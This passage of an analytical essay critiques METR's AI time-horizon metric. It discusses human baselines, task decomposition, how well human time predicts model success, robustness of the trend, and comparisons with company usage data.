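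But the reply also implies that human time depends on the available tools as well as the task, and tools improve. If the people in the human baseline may use Excel, a payroll task takes only as long as setting up the spreadsheet, and the 54 weeks attributed to Excel no longer apply.

The time a person needs for a task can now depend on whether they use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of machine-learning tasks, notes that METR let people use language models on its longest research tasks. The WeirdML baseline instead assumes a typical AI researcher with no AI help. Suppose a task takes eight hours without an AI assistant and two hours with one. A model that succeeds on half of such tasks has an eight-hour horizon if the human baseline excludes AI help and a two-hour horizon if it includes it.

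If testers kept updating the tools, an unchanged model's horizon would shrink every year, much as a calculator made in 2006 has lost part of its lead over the record holder. Fixing the tools at those of a particular year would avoid this and seems better for tracking progress. An employer would still want to know how the model compares with staff using today's tools.

### Work that splits into pieces

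METR has a rule that excludes some of the parody's longest tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each and finish in an hour. It treats a search through ten million words the same way. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

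A retirement simulation that would take a person eleven months takes Excel 51 seconds. The simulation runs many independent scenarios, so under METR's rule it is a short task repeated many times. The eleven months therefore measure the amount of work rather than its difficulty.

The rule is sensible, but it can't exclude every task that is easy for computers. If a bank rounds the interest on a loan to the nearest cent each month, calculating one month's interest requires the previous month's balance. At a minute a month, a schedule of 360 monthly payments takes six hours by hand, and 360 people would be no faster than one. The schedule is a chain of dependent steps, as METR requires, but Excel calculates it instantly because every step uses the same formula.

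So METR has to consider the structure of a task as well as the hours it takes. Debugging is hard to split, and it also repeatedly requires decisions that can't be made by following a fixed rule. The rule about splitting tests only whether a task is hard to split.

### A stated kind of task

METR could also reply that it never claimed to measure everything. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. Excel would do very badly on METR's tasks. Kwa said of the parody that automatic marking doesn't limit a test to what Excel is good at, because a program can also mark reasoning questions, which Excel can't answer.

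The drawback of this reply is that a horizon then describes a system together with a set of tasks. Excel can, without contradiction, have a 54-week horizon for sums that people do by hand and a horizon of practically zero for software tasks. A long horizon is evidence of general intelligence only if the tasks are broad, so METR, like Legg and Hutter, needs breadth to exclude the calculator.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that even within a stated domain, tasks may vary too much for hours to measure their difficulty. Software engineering, for example, includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The essay also asks whether sailing the Northwest Passage, which took Roald Amundsen about three years, was three fifths as hard as discovering information theory, which took Claude Shannon about five.

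One reader replied that human working time can predict things without a theory of difficulty behind it. Researchers found that language models improve in a regular way as they grow, and relied on this pattern before anyone could fully explain it. Another reader said that how long a person took is the simplest question one can ask about how they solved a problem. On both views, the value of the measure depends on whether human time predicts which tasks models can do.

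### How well human time predicts success

Human working time predicts model success quite well on METR's own tasks. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeed. Much of this predictive power comes from tasks that take people only a few seconds. When a reader of *How to game the METR plot* left those out, the figure fell to 51%. Human time can easily separate five-second tasks from five-hour ones, but it is less reliable for predicting which of two tasks of similar length a model will fail more often.

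METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they tried.

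Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond the longest tasks so far, where it could turn flat or steep again.

They also estimated each model's ability without human units, based on which tasks it solved and how hard those tasks were for the other models. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. *How to game the METR plot* similarly recovered the upward trend from each model's overall success rate and the list of task lengths, without using data on which tasks the model had solved. METR's chart may therefore rank models correctly even where the human minutes are wrong, although the minutes do give it a unit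 that people understand.

Some of the task times are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share is much higher for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR listed the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

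Having few tasks can also produce odd results. The original set had just 14 tasks that take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

### Coffee in two minutes

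Human time is a much less dependable guide outside METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which it predicted models' success poorly, one by METR on questions about videos and the other on a broad range of tasks from the labour market. In a list of the method's limits for METR, Kwa adds SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of priced coding jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

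Where the method works, the same model can have very different horizons for different kinds of task. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for screen-based computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. A model with a two-hour horizon for software might have a horizon of only one to three minutes for screen-based computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

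METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in several domains, so the growth seems to generalize better than any particular horizon length. But a single horizon for "AI" would have the same problem as a total score for intelligence, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give making coffee relative to writing code. Separate horizons for each domain would form the kind of profile Chilson and Schwitzgebel would accept, with every entry conveniently in hours.

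### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks no longer gave reliable results above 16 hours. Too few tasks were too hard for the best models, so small choices in the analysis had begun to affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

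In November 2026 METR published results on a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

The method is largely the same, but the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. One task asked models to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

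Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. Two tasks that each take a person 20 hours could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and measuring human time would not reveal the difference. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* warned in 2025 that tasks suitable for benchmarks also tend to be suitable for training, so benchmark scores may overstate what models can do.

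Longer tasks are also expensive to time. If four people each spend 30 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 15 eight-hour days of work to get a single number. For much longer horizons, it isn't clear what to time. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. METR's earlier tasks involved no interaction with a person, so they can't be used to decide between the two.

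### Why the trend is steadier than the levels

Errors in human times affect a model's horizon much more than the rate of progress. Suppose three successive models have horizons of one, two and four hours, but the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have. The correct horizons are then 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, which are half the original figures, but each model's horizon is still double the one before.

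ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of people who tried each task, failed attempts, and tasks with only estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between people, repeated on every task, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

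METR's own revisions show a similar pattern, though its trend was less steady. When it changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR's uncertainty about any one model is also large. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours.

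An error in the human times distorts the trend if it grows with the length of the task, but not if it is consistent. ErnestScribbler gives an example that the published data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. Kwa acknowledges a similar worry about the long tasks, since most of their times are estimates.

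METR leaves out the times of people who fail a task because they often fail for irrelevant reasons, but if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people, like models, become less reliable as tasks get longer. If only 40% of skilled people could finish a 100-hour task, a model that finished it 45% of the time would outperform them, yet such tasks would lie beyond its 50% horizon.

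### Twelve minutes at the office

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with horizons based on OpenAI and Google data about the tasks their staff give to models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's data, which would be about 12 minutes.

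Part of the gap may be due to the extrapolation, since Naam's 26.7 hours was converted from Epoch AI's index of model ability rather than measured by METR. The Excel essay used METR's own data to calculate an 80% horizon of about three hours for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Some of the difference in estimated task length could come from whose working time is measured. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for a year might need 20 minutes. If companies judge length by how long their own staff would take, they would count the same work as 20 minutes, while METR would count it as two hours.

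The results also depend on how the work is marked. METR's programs check whether a result passes fixed tests, while a colleague also has to be able to use it. METR found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Real requests can also be impossible, or too vague for anyone to carry out. If that were true of more than a fifth of requests at every length, no system could reach 80% success, so even the most able would have an 80% horizon of zero. Kwa gives the same reason for not reporting 99% horizons, which would be spoiled if just 2% of tasks were broken.

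An 80% horizon of 12 minutes also does not determine how often the models succeed at longer jobs. If success fell with human time as it does in the worked example, the 50% horizon would be five times as long, or about an hour. If human time predicted success less well in real work than in METR's tests, success would fall more slowly as jobs got longer, and the 50% horizon would be even longer.

Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't justify handing a model two days of office work. METR gives much the same warning, and Naam credits it with understanding the problem. The comparison weakens attempts to extend METR's trend line to ordinary work much more than it weakens METR's claim about its own tasks. To find out whether a model can do a particular job, someone still has to try it on that job. Epoch AI did this with six models, including the two that lead its index, and *How good are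 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
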